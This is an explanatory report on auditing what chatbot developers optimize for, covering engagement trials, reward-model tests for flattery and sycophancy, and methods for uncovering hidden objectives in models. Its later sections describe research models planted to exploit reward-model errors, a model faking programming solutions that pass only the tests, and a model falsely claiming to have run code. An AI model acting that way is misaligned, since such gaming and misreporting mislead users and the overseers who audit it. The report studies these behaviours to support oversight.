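In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points. An A/B test that ended after the first conversation would have overstated the long-run advantage in appeal nearly threefold.

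The effect on attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. People were sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, by 6 points on average. Most of the growth in this difference came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the trial. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health from four weeks of use. Users found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the others.

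Design choices don't always matter this much. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalization did, although personalization changed some attitudes and behavior around seeking advice and sharing information. The researchers had planned the sample to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed a difference as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

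### From feeds to chatbots

With both social media feeds and chatbots, people were drawn to versions that served them less well by some other measure. Twitter users spent more time with a ranking whose political tweets they valued less, and people who discussed a dispute with a chatbot wanted to return to the one that left them less willing to make amends. This is reason to suspect that engagement is a poor proxy for benefit in chatbots too.

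Effect sizes from feeds are harder to apply to chatbots. A feed selects from posts that other people have written, while a chatbot can write something new for one person. The chatbot therefore has many more permissible outputs to choose from, which might make its objective matter more. But the population effect in feeds depends on writers competing for readers, which has no direct equivalent in private conversations.

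The lasting effect on X may not carry over to chatbots either. It probably came from the accounts people had begun to follow. A chatbot's closest equivalent is its memory of earlier conversations, which in the DeepMind trial mattered less than repeated use. The sycophantic chatbot in the three-week trial had no such memory but still affected people's satisfaction with their social lives.

In the chatbot trials, Fang, Cheng, Ibrahim, Kirk and their colleagues all changed the chatbot's behavior directly, through instructions or steering. None of them trained two chatbots toward different objectives and then followed the users. When researchers trained a model on people's ratings in the PRISM-X study, its sycophancy rose by only half a point on a ten-point scale, so a developer that stopped training on ratings might change its users' lives by less than these trials suggest. But Cheng and colleagues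 checked that their sycophantic chatbot approved of users about as often as commercial products did, so the behavior they tested was not exaggerated.

Training has clearly made a difference to how persuasive models are. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that further training made small, freely available models as persuasive as the most advanced ones. Akbulut and colleagues describe a study of political persuasion in which tailoring arguments to the individual had only a small effect compared with such training.

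Where researchers found a difference that outlasted the session, it was usually between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. An individual would hardly notice a change of that size, but it can matter across a large population. Suppose that satisfaction with social life follows a bell curve and that 5% of people fall below a level that would worry a doctor. If a chatbot lowered everyone's satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations, 7.4% would fall below it. Among 100 million users, that would be 2.4 million more people. (The 5% and the 100 million are invented, and the calculation assumes that the effect is the same for everyone and lasts.)

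No one knows yet whether the drop in social satisfaction after three weeks would fade, as the appeal of the relationship-seeking chatbot did, or grow, as people's sadness at losing it did. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on extended chatbot use, notes that controlled trials typically run for weeks and that people behave differently when they know someone is recording them. A company could measure longer-term effects by keeping a random group of users on an older version for a year, but no one has published results of that kind.

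## What would an audit of the objective have to examine?

An audit of the objective independently examines what a developer optimized for and the records that show it. The clearest precedent comes from health care, where researchers traced a racial gap to the quantity an algorithm predicted, then narrowed the gap by changing that quantity. An audit of a chatbot would need more kinds of records, because a chatbot's optimization target has more parts and the developer usually keeps them private.

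### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The program's stated goal was to find people with complex health needs.

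The researchers had unusually complete data. Through a large academic hospital, they obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They could also see the insurance claims used as inputs, the quantity the algorithm predicted, and the patients' later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished their analysis.

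The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it passed one common test of fairness because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. At the median score, Black patients averaged $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

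The objective explains both results, because the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict total medical spending. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they faced more barriers to care and, in some cases, discrimination. The fairness test's result was correct for cost, but the program was meant to identify illness, which accurate cost predictions underestimated in Black patients.

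Obermeyer and colleagues then changed the objective and kept the rest of the method the same. They trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, each to predict a different quantity, and compared the 3% of patients that each one ranked highest.

| Quantity predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
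| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each algorithm also did reasonably well at predicting the quantities that the other two were built for, so a buyer could have defended any of them. Yet the choice nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group that would get help. (A better-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. It measures the size of the gap, not the effect of changing the predicted quantity.)

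The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

Later audits of this kind may need less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that used the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, to identify cost as the distorted quantity. The method still had to compare cost with other outcomes, so an auditor would need data on an outcome the developer had not optimized.

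### The records behind a chatbot

The researchers knew which single number the health algorithm predicted. A chatbot's target combines reward signals with selection metrics, and the table lists the records an auditor could use to identify that target.

| Record | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signals and their weights | What training pushed upward, and how much of one signal could make up for a loss in another | Whether each signal measures what its name suggests |
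| Reward models | Which replies earn high scores | How much those scores count in the total reward |
| Instructions to raters | What the developer asked people or AI judges to favor | What they actually favored |
| Training data mixture | Which subjects, users and examples of good behavior the model learned from | How strongly each part affected the model |
| Rejected candidates | What the developer gave up when it chose the released version | Why it made that choice |
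| A/B results | Which measures rose and fell among real users | Which of those measures decided the release |
| Launch decisions | Who approved the release, on what grounds and over which objections | Whether the written reasons were the real ones |
| Staff targets and bonuses | What employees gain by raising a particular number | Whether the incentive changed any given decision |

Rejected candidates are easy to overlook, but they can turn a release into a measurement. Recall the homework company that released version D, with which 66% of students finished their assignments and 38% came back the next day. It could have released version C, with 74% and 34%. Suppose that the company values a percentage point of return visits w times as much as a point of finished assignments. It prefers D to C only if

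66 + 38w > 74 + 34w

which means that w is greater than 2. D also beats the other three versions at any such value. An auditor with figures for all five versions could therefore conclude that the company values return visits more than twice as highly as finished work, while an auditor who saw only D could not estimate w at all. The calculation assumes that the company considered nothing else and that the measurements were precise, so an auditor would want the finalists from many launches. Sycophancy scores for the versions that lost to HH would help explain the GPT-4o update in the same way.

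Staff targets affect which results employees look for and how they describe them, though the targets don't adjust the model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, auditors need to understand the incentives of the people who write internal documents in order to judge how far to trust those documents. The goal of raising ChatGPT's daily users by 5%, for instance, would give an auditor a reason to check whether employees gave return visits more weight in the next few launch decisions.

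### Why access to the model is not enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and study its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the system's inner workings, including its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and internal activity, and can train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between. Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as source code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

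Almost everything in the table of records requires outside-the-box access. A reward model is a partial exception because an auditor can test it like any other model, but only if the developer provides it. White-box access to the released chatbot would not include the reward weights that shaped it or the versions the developer rejected.

Examining the finished model cannot always show what its developer optimized for. In the earlier example, a stricter safety criterion led two homework companies with different targets to release the same version, C. An auditor with full access to C's parameters would find the same numbers at both companies. Only the companies' records of how they compared C with the other versions could show that their targets differed.

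White-box access is still valuable for questions about the model itself. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who worries that a chatbot tailors its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which this doesn't happen. If no classifier could tell a liberal user from a conservative one from the model's internal activity, that would be stronger evidence against tailoring.

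A developer's description of its training might also be out of date or wrong, so an auditor would have to confirm separately that the records match the real training. Direct testing doesn't have this weakness, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because black-box results reflect how the system would really behave. An objective audit therefore supplements behavioral testing rather than replacing it.

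Labels for access can also mislead. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts the training procedure and source code as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify them as outside-the-box access, which can range from a short public summary to complete training records. A reader of an audit report that mentions only "white-box access" therefore cannot tell whether the auditor saw the reward signals.

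### Existing plans for looking at training

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and other dangerous behavior, divides audits into five categories in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023). One, the training design audit, examines the training data, the computing power and the design of the training process. Another, the governance audit, examines institutions and can include their incentives. An objective audit would need parts of both, since training design covers reward signals and governance covers launch decisions and staff targets.

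Apollo made a more detailed proposal in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). It describes three kinds of assessment:

- **Checkpoint evaluations** test versions of the model saved during training.
- **Data inspections** examine the examples, training tasks, reward models and model outputs from training.
- **Process reviews** examine a log of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded.

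Apollo's aim is to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend, so its main interest is the learned objective. But process reviews would also help with the optimization target. A developer that sees bad behavior during training might repair the faulty grader that rewarded it, or might add examples of better behavior. Apollo points out that each response can be reasonable while the whole series becomes an optimization process in its own right, which an inspection of the training data alone would miss. (Apollo intends to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in seeing them become standard.)

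Trade secrets are the main obstacle. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that someone could pass on in a few sentences. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much an auditor can copy. But an auditor could memorize a list of reward weights, so the developer would have to rely on a nondisclosure agreement to protect it. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, whose details matter less to competitors. Studying old runs would help auditors develop their methods, but it would not show what a company is optimizing for now.

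*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be. The table shows what each level would offer an audit of the objective. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Evidence about the objective | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The company's own statements about its training | $300,000–600,000 |
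| AAL-2 | Months or longer | Samples of training logs and data, decision records, interviews with product and safety staff | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Training data, detailed logs and the authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

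At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's account largely on trust. For our purposes, this means that the auditor learns the stated target, which the public may already know. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could compare that statement with evidence. But it depends on samples, and a few revealing decisions are easy to miss. Suppose that a company made 40 launch decisions and in three of them overrode a warning because a version did well on retention. An auditor who read the records of ten randomly chosen launches would have a 41% chance of missing all three. (These numbers are invented.)

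In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described AAL-1 as achievable. It predicted that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, and AAL-3 in early 2027 at the earliest. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users.

The proposal also has a narrower purpose than an audit of the objective. It covers emotional dependence on AI but not the gradual loss of skills as people rely on AI for analytical work. An auditor who followed it could therefore give the homework company a good report without asking whether students were learning anything. That isn't a flaw in an audit of safety and security practices, but a high assurance level alone would not answer a parent's question.

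### Probing a reward model for flattery

A reward model is the part of the target that an auditor can test most directly. Suppose that the homework company hands over the model that predicts how clear adult raters would find an explanation. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The auditor starts with a student who asks for the sum of 3/4 and 1/8. A plain reply converts 3/4 to 6/8 and gives the answer, 7/8. A flattering reply is identical except that it begins "What a brilliant question!" The reward model scores the plain reply 1.2 and the flattering one 1.7. By the earlier formula for reward models, a gap of 0.5 means that the model expects raters to prefer the flattering reply 62% of the time:

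1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.62

One pair could be a fluke, so the auditor repeats the test with 200 questions. The average gap is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.18 to 0.62. The flattering reply scores higher in 60% of pairs. The auditor then shows the same pairs to people, who find the flattering reply clearer only half the time. The reward model therefore rates flattery higher than the people whose judgments it is supposed to predict.

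The auditor needs the reward weights to find out how much this matters. Flattery raises the clarity score by 0.4 on average, and that score makes up 30% of the helper's reward, so flattery adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 points. A correct answer adds 0.5 points, so flattery can't make up for a wrong answer, but it can make one correct answer score higher than another. If the company had put 90% of the weight on clarity and 10% on correctness, flattery would add 0.36 points and a correct answer only 0.1, so a flattering wrong answer could score higher than a plain correct one.

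Even a small bonus can have a large effect on behavior. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point during reinforcement learning. If β is the strength of this penalty, then training that fully optimizes the reward changes the odds of a flattering reply as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(bonus ÷ β)

With a bonus of 0.12 and β at 0.05, the odds of a flattering reply rise 11-fold. If the bonus is the same for every question, a helper that flattered students in 10% of its replies at the start would do so in about 55% by the end.

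This probe is itself a behavioral evaluation, and it could miss a kind of flattery the auditor didn't think of. But it tests a component of the training objective, so a score gap is direct evidence of what training rewards. The same test on the finished chatbot would show only how the chatbot behaves.

### What tests of reward models have found

In practice, the two replies usually differ in more than one way. A language model that adds flattery to a reply may also make it longer or change its style. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, dealt with this by having a language model rewrite each reply twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, so that both replies in a pair carried traces of rewriting. They tested flattery, length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness, using 100 pairs for each and three human judgments per pair.

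Skew measures the share of pairs in which the model prefers the altered reply, and miscalibration measures the share in which it disagrees with the majority of human raters. Across the five features, models disagreed with that majority in 39.4% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, reward models did so in more than half.

The results on flattery were more mixed. Four reward models scored the flattering reply higher about as often as people preferred it, although their rankings of particular pairs often differed from people's. But when GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the replies, they chose the flattering one about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer that replaces human raters with AI judges like these may reward more flattery than its users want.

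*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark, and found problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy. On average, the models' accuracy at preferring a correct answer to a wrong one fell by 22.6% when the correct answer began by admitting uncertainty. Training a homework helper with such a model would encourage it to sound sure of itself. Removing a single pattern from the reward model's internal activity reduced the biases about length and uncertainty, but this method did not work well on sycophancy.

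Repairing one bias can also make another worse. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to stop them from favoring long answers, penalized long answers even when those answers were correct. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can redirect training toward others, and that a correction for length is most likely to affect sycophancy and expressed confidence. An auditor should therefore repeat the whole set of probes after each repair.

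*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tests a more serious form of sycophancy than flattery: agreeing with a user who states something false. For each prompt containing a false statement, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them all with public reward models. For a significant portion of the prompts, the replies that agreed had a higher average reward.

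Raters' instructions may not reveal such a problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had Google's Gemma model choose between replies according to the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, and then fitted a reward model whose coefficients showed how much each trait raised or lowered the score. The coefficient for sycophancy was positive, although an auditor who read only the constitution would have expected it to be negative.

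But a positive gap does not always indicate a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports on three large collections of human preferences. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. An auditor of the homework helper should therefore test it with students who are right as well as students who are wrong, because a reward for confirming correct answers encourages good teaching.

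Most of these results concern reward models that anyone can download. They show that the faults are common and that a probe can detect them, but a company's private reward model might be better or worse.

### Does OpenAI optimize for time spent?

In January 2026, OpenAI made a promise that an audit of the objective could check. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which announced a plan to show ads to some users, says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This was firmer than OpenAI's August 2025 announcement, which only ranked time spent below usefulness and also mentioned tracking return visits.

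Tracking return visits doesn't contradict the promise, but optimizing for them could still increase the time people spend:

time per week = visits per week × minutes per visit

Suppose that an average user visits three times a week for ten minutes. If OpenAI released a version that raised this to four visits of nine minutes, weekly use would rise from 30 minutes to 36, even though each visit was shorter and nobody at the company had considered total time. (These numbers are invented.)

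OpenAI has a reasonable case. The company argues that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, for example when it books an appointment for someone. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Ads appear below the answers and, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), don't influence their content. In most campaigns, advertisers bid for clicks or for results such as purchases, so more time in ChatGPT doesn't automatically bring in money.

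Critics doubt that the promise will last. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) argued in response to the announcement that once a company earns money from ads, it is hard not to optimize for more of them. He hoped that ads would stay a small part of OpenAI's business. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, less than 200 days after launch, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* suggests that regulators could require independent audits of AI advertising and a strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and those that align the model.

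These are arguments about incentives, and an incentive to break a promise doesn't show that a company has broken it. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, and in August that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience remained strong. It gave no figures in either announcement and did not explain how it measures trust.

The company's records could settle much of this. The table lists what an auditor might find.

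| Record | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signals and weights | No signal rewards longer sessions or more messages | A prediction that the user will continue has a positive weight |
| A/B results and rejected candidates | OpenAI has released versions that reduced time spent because users finished sooner | Versions that increased time spent usually won, even when users were less satisfied |
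| Launch decisions | Reviewers treated a rise in time spent as neutral or as a possible warning | Reviewers cited a rise in time spent as a reason to release |
| Staff targets and bonuses | Targets concern completed tasks or long-term satisfaction | Pay depends on minutes, messages or the number of ads shown |

A more useful chatbot may also attract more use, so an auditor could not tell whether OpenAI selected for time spent just by counting how often it released the version people used longer. Suppose that in 24 of 30 launches, users spent more time with the released version than with the runner-up. If time were unrelated to whatever decided the releases, a result at least this lopsided would occur less than once in 1,000 times. But OpenAI could still have chosen the better version each time without considering time. The auditor would learn more from launches in which users spent more time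 with one version but were more satisfied with the other.

An auditor would also have to decide how broadly to read the promise. Suppose the records showed no reward for time spent, but showed that OpenAI decided most launches by their effect on daily return visits. OpenAI's sentence would be literally true, but a user who took it to mean that the company does not optimize for engagement would be wrong. An audit report should state both findings.

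The promise that ads don't influence answers needs a similar check. OpenAI could keep its ad system separate from the model that writes the answers and still let ads affect that model indirectly. If two versions of the model were equally helpful but one led to more ad clicks, reviewers who considered revenue when deciding which to launch would favor that one. Over many releases, the answers could shift toward topics and phrasings that lead to ad clicks, even if no advertiser paid for a particular reply. To rule this out, an auditor would need to know which measures the reviewers saw when they compared versions, and whether ad revenue was one of them.

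## Can the objective be recovered from the finished model?

An auditor who cannot see a developer's training records can still try to infer which reward would explain the finished model's replies, or search the model for a hidden objective. Both approaches have worked in experiments, mostly on models whose reward or objective the researchers had chosen themselves. But neither reliably reveals what the developer was optimizing for.

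### Inferring a reward from pairs of replies

Several rewards can usually explain the same behavior, so *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates how plausible each possible reward is instead of settling on one.

The researchers tested the method on a reward they already knew. A public classifier scored text for toxicity, and less toxic text earned a higher reward. They trained several small language models on this reward and kept a copy of each from before training. On high-risk prompts, 12–26% of the original models' continuations were toxic, and training cut this to 2% or less for most of them. These models would rightly have passed a behavioral evaluation for toxicity. The researchers then tried to infer the reward from the models' replies.

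The auditor gives the same prompt to the original and the trained model and collects a pair of replies, each about 20 tokens long. A language model converts each reply into a list of numbers, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, called features. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features:

R(reply) = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

The auditor wants to know the weights, θ. The method treats the trained model's reply as the preferred one in each pair and adapts the earlier formula for reward models, known as the Bradley–Terry formula:

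P(trained reply preferred | θ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−α(R(trained reply) − R(original reply)))

Here α is a constant that sets how strongly a difference in reward affects the preference. The auditor starts with a prior, a distribution that treats all the features alike and centers every weight on zero. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the evidence:

P(θ | pairs) is proportional to P(θ) × P(pair 1 | θ) × P(pair 2 | θ) × …

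The result is the posterior, which shows how plausible each set of weights is after the auditor has seen the pairs. A wide posterior means many different rewards still fit the pairs.

Suppose that an auditor of the homework helper is considering two rewards. One pays 2 points for a complete solution and the other pays 2 points for praise. If the trained helper's reply has both and the original's has neither, each reward gives that pair a probability of 0.88 (with α at 1), so the auditor learns nothing. A thousand such pairs would be no better. But if the trained reply is complete without praise and the original reply has praise without a solution, the probability is 0.88 under the first reward and 0.12 under the second. That single pair raises the probability of the first reward from 50% to 88%. (These numbers are invented.)

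Bou and colleagues divided their pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next, and the posterior narrowed every time. They then checked the inferred reward by using it to retrain the original model. With the reward from the first round, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the later rewards, its replies stayed fluent and toxicity fell about as far as under the true reward.

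The inferred reward ranked the trained model's reply above the original model's in 75% of pairs for the 1-billion-parameter model and 77% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Guessing would give 50%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a reward for helpfulness, the figure was about 73% for both.

An auditor can also use the posterior to detect when the inferred reward is unreliable. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and compared the resulting outputs with ordinary ones. In pairs with one output of each kind, the inferred reward was more uncertain for the output from the altered prompt 86–88% of the time. An ordinary toxicity score distinguished the two kinds only slightly better than chance.

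### Why a good fit may still be the wrong reward

A narrow posterior rules out most of the rewards the method covers, but the method covers only weighted sums of a fixed set of features. If no feature captures praise, for example, more pairs won't reveal a reward for it.

The posterior may also be too narrow. Five rounds left much less uncertainty than one, but the inferred reward ranked pairs no more accurately (75.2% against 76.0%). Exact calculations would give the same posterior from the same data in one round or five, so the extra certainty must come from the approximation or from a difference in the data. The approximation treats the weights as independent, which usually understates the uncertainty when two features tend to appear together, as completeness and praise did in the homework example.

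Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a more flexible neural network in place of the weighted sum. Their method reverses the earlier formula for how a bonus changes a model's behavior:

reward ÷ β = ln(P(reply | trained model) ÷ P(reply | original model)) + a constant for each prompt

In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.12 raised the share of flattering replies from 10% to 55% when the penalty β was 0.05. An auditor who observed that rise could calculate that the bonus was about 2.4 times β. But a bonus of 0.24 with β at 0.10 would have had the same effect, so the auditor couldn't determine the size of the bonus from the replies alone.

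Beigi and colleagues reconstruct the reward by training the network to pick out the trained model's reply from a set that also includes four replies from the original model. The score it uses to choose becomes the estimated reward. In tests on five known reward models, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings of replies ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but it is the highest of the five results. When two replies were compared, the estimated and true rewards gave the same reply the higher score 84–88% of the time.

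The researchers also retrained the original model on the estimated reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's replies to those of the model trained on the true reward in 46–49% of comparisons, so the two were hard to tell apart. But a different method, which trained directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, reproduced the behavior slightly better. Successful retraining therefore shows that the estimated reward is sufficient to produce the behavior, but not that the developer used it. Beigi and colleagues say their method does not need to recover the original reward.

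*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes a third method, which adds a second component to the reward and trains it only on "failures", the pairs that the current estimate gets wrong or scores almost equally. Each failure adds a constraint, so fewer rewards remain possible. This helps only if the constraint is right, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may mistake an ambiguous pair for an error.

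A small model retrained on the resulting reward gave toxic replies about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for a reward from standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4% for the true reward. The evidence that the reward itself was more accurate is weaker. The table gives the reward's distance from the true reward, after adjusting for scale, so lower is better. F1 measures how well each reward identified the preferred replies.

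| Method | Distance from true reward | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, two versions | 0.69 and 0.71 | 0.75 and 0.76 |
| Failures identified with toxicity labels | 0.67 and 0.63 | 0.75 and 0.76 |
| Failures identified without labels | 0.85 and 0.82 | 0.77 and 0.80 |

Without labels, the method was the best at classifying replies but the worst at recovering the reward, although the paper's text reports that it had the lowest error. An auditor could supply toxicity labels only after guessing that toxicity mattered to the reward.

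All three methods also need a version of the model from before the training in question, which companies seldom release for a commercial chatbot. An auditor might use the previous public release instead, but the differences would then reflect everything the company had changed since, including new examples of good responses and its choice among candidate models. The method would summarize all of these changes as a single reward.

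### Four teams look for a planted objective

An auditor can also investigate the model directly. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an exercise at Anthropic in which one group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective and four teams tried to discover it.

The trained model did whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew the ratings were mistaken. The researchers had invented 52 such mistakes, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on documents describing all 52, then trained it to exploit 47. It also exploited the other five, and new ones that the researchers told it about later. The researchers take this as evidence that the model had learned a general objective, since the 52 behaviors had nothing else in common.

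The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. They investigated freely for a while, and then the organizers gave them one of the odd behaviors and asked them to identify its cause and any other behaviors with the same cause. To win, a team had to attribute the behavior to errors in reward models and list the 52 errors.

Three teams won. They asked the model about its behavior, searched the training data and examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into parts, called features, that people can often interpret. Their breakthrough was finding the few training documents that described the errors. On the fastest team, one researcher needed only 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and found that one of the features it activated was also active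 on those documents.

The fourth team, the only one without access to the training data, failed. An auditor who has only the model would be in the same position. Four teams are too few to prove that the lack of access caused the failure, but Marks and colleagues call the data crucial.

Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search of the training data for the same sentence turned up the documents as well as the autoencoder did, so the fastest team's result is weak evidence that researchers can read a hidden objective from a model's internal activity. The autoencoder was more useful for explaining a particular behavior. When the model added chocolate to a recipe, features about reward-model errors were active, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the addition. A search of the training data for that recipe found only other recipes.

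The exercise was easier than a real audit in one important way, because a small set of documents explained everything that was wrong with the model. If a company rewards replies for bringing users back, its training data may contain no document describing that reward.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B to compare investigative tools. They implanted each of 14 behaviors in four models trained in different ways. One behavior was trying to make users emotionally attached, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The models seldom disclosed these behaviors when asked.

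An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them described the implanted behavior. The table gives some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
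| A second AI writes varied openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only black-box access. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on the two more resistant groups. Across all the tools, success averaged 51.3% in the easiest group and 22.2% in the hardest.

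One reason is that useful evidence did not always lead the agent to the right guess. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder detected features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The autoencoder did help with another model, which was biased against AI regulation. The agent discovered this bias in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, 8 with the autoencoder, and 15 with each of two black-box tools.

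The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, and a stronger one might use the white-box evidence better. But the task was easier than a real audit because the agent knew there was a behavior to find and could still succeed after making nine wrong guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviors implanted by narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that emerge gradually.

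AuditBench measures whether an investigator can identify a model's behavior, not where it came from. If a chatbot tried to make users attached to it, the company might have rewarded longer conversations, or the behavior might have come from romantic fiction in the training text. An auditor who knew about the behavior would still have good reason to ask the company what it had rewarded in training.

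### Newer tools and harder tests

Several groups have since used the AuditBench models to test new tools. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) created hundreds of models with known behaviors, then trained a single small add-on to make each model describe its own learned behaviors. An agent with this tool succeeded on 59% of AuditBench investigations. The paper gives 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench reports 58%, so the improvement may be only about one point. *WaXup* (2026) reports a further improvement in this kind of training.

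Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on a replica of the model from the four-team exercise. In 100 answers to general questions, the replica reported 16 of its 52 behaviors, compared with two without the add-on. None of the answers mentioned trying to score well with reward models, so an auditor reading them would have learned about some strange habits but not the objective that connected them.

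*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model has a suspected behavior by measuring how easily the model learns it. An auditor who thinks the homework helper clings to students who want to leave would write a few hundred obvious examples of clinging and train the helper on them, letting only a small, random share of the trainable parameters change. A model that already clings in some situation the auditor hasn't found should learn to cling everywhere sooner than a similar model that doesn't. Neither model learns if too few parameters can change, and both learn if too many can.

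The researchers tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes outputs false claims that it has run code. Ordinary test prompts had not revealed this behavior. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% as much of it as training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an extensive search of prompts had not found in the model. Nobody had implanted the false claims, whereas most evidence about hidden behaviors comes from implanted ones. But the auditor needs to suspect the right behavior first, and Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with other tools in a realistic audit.

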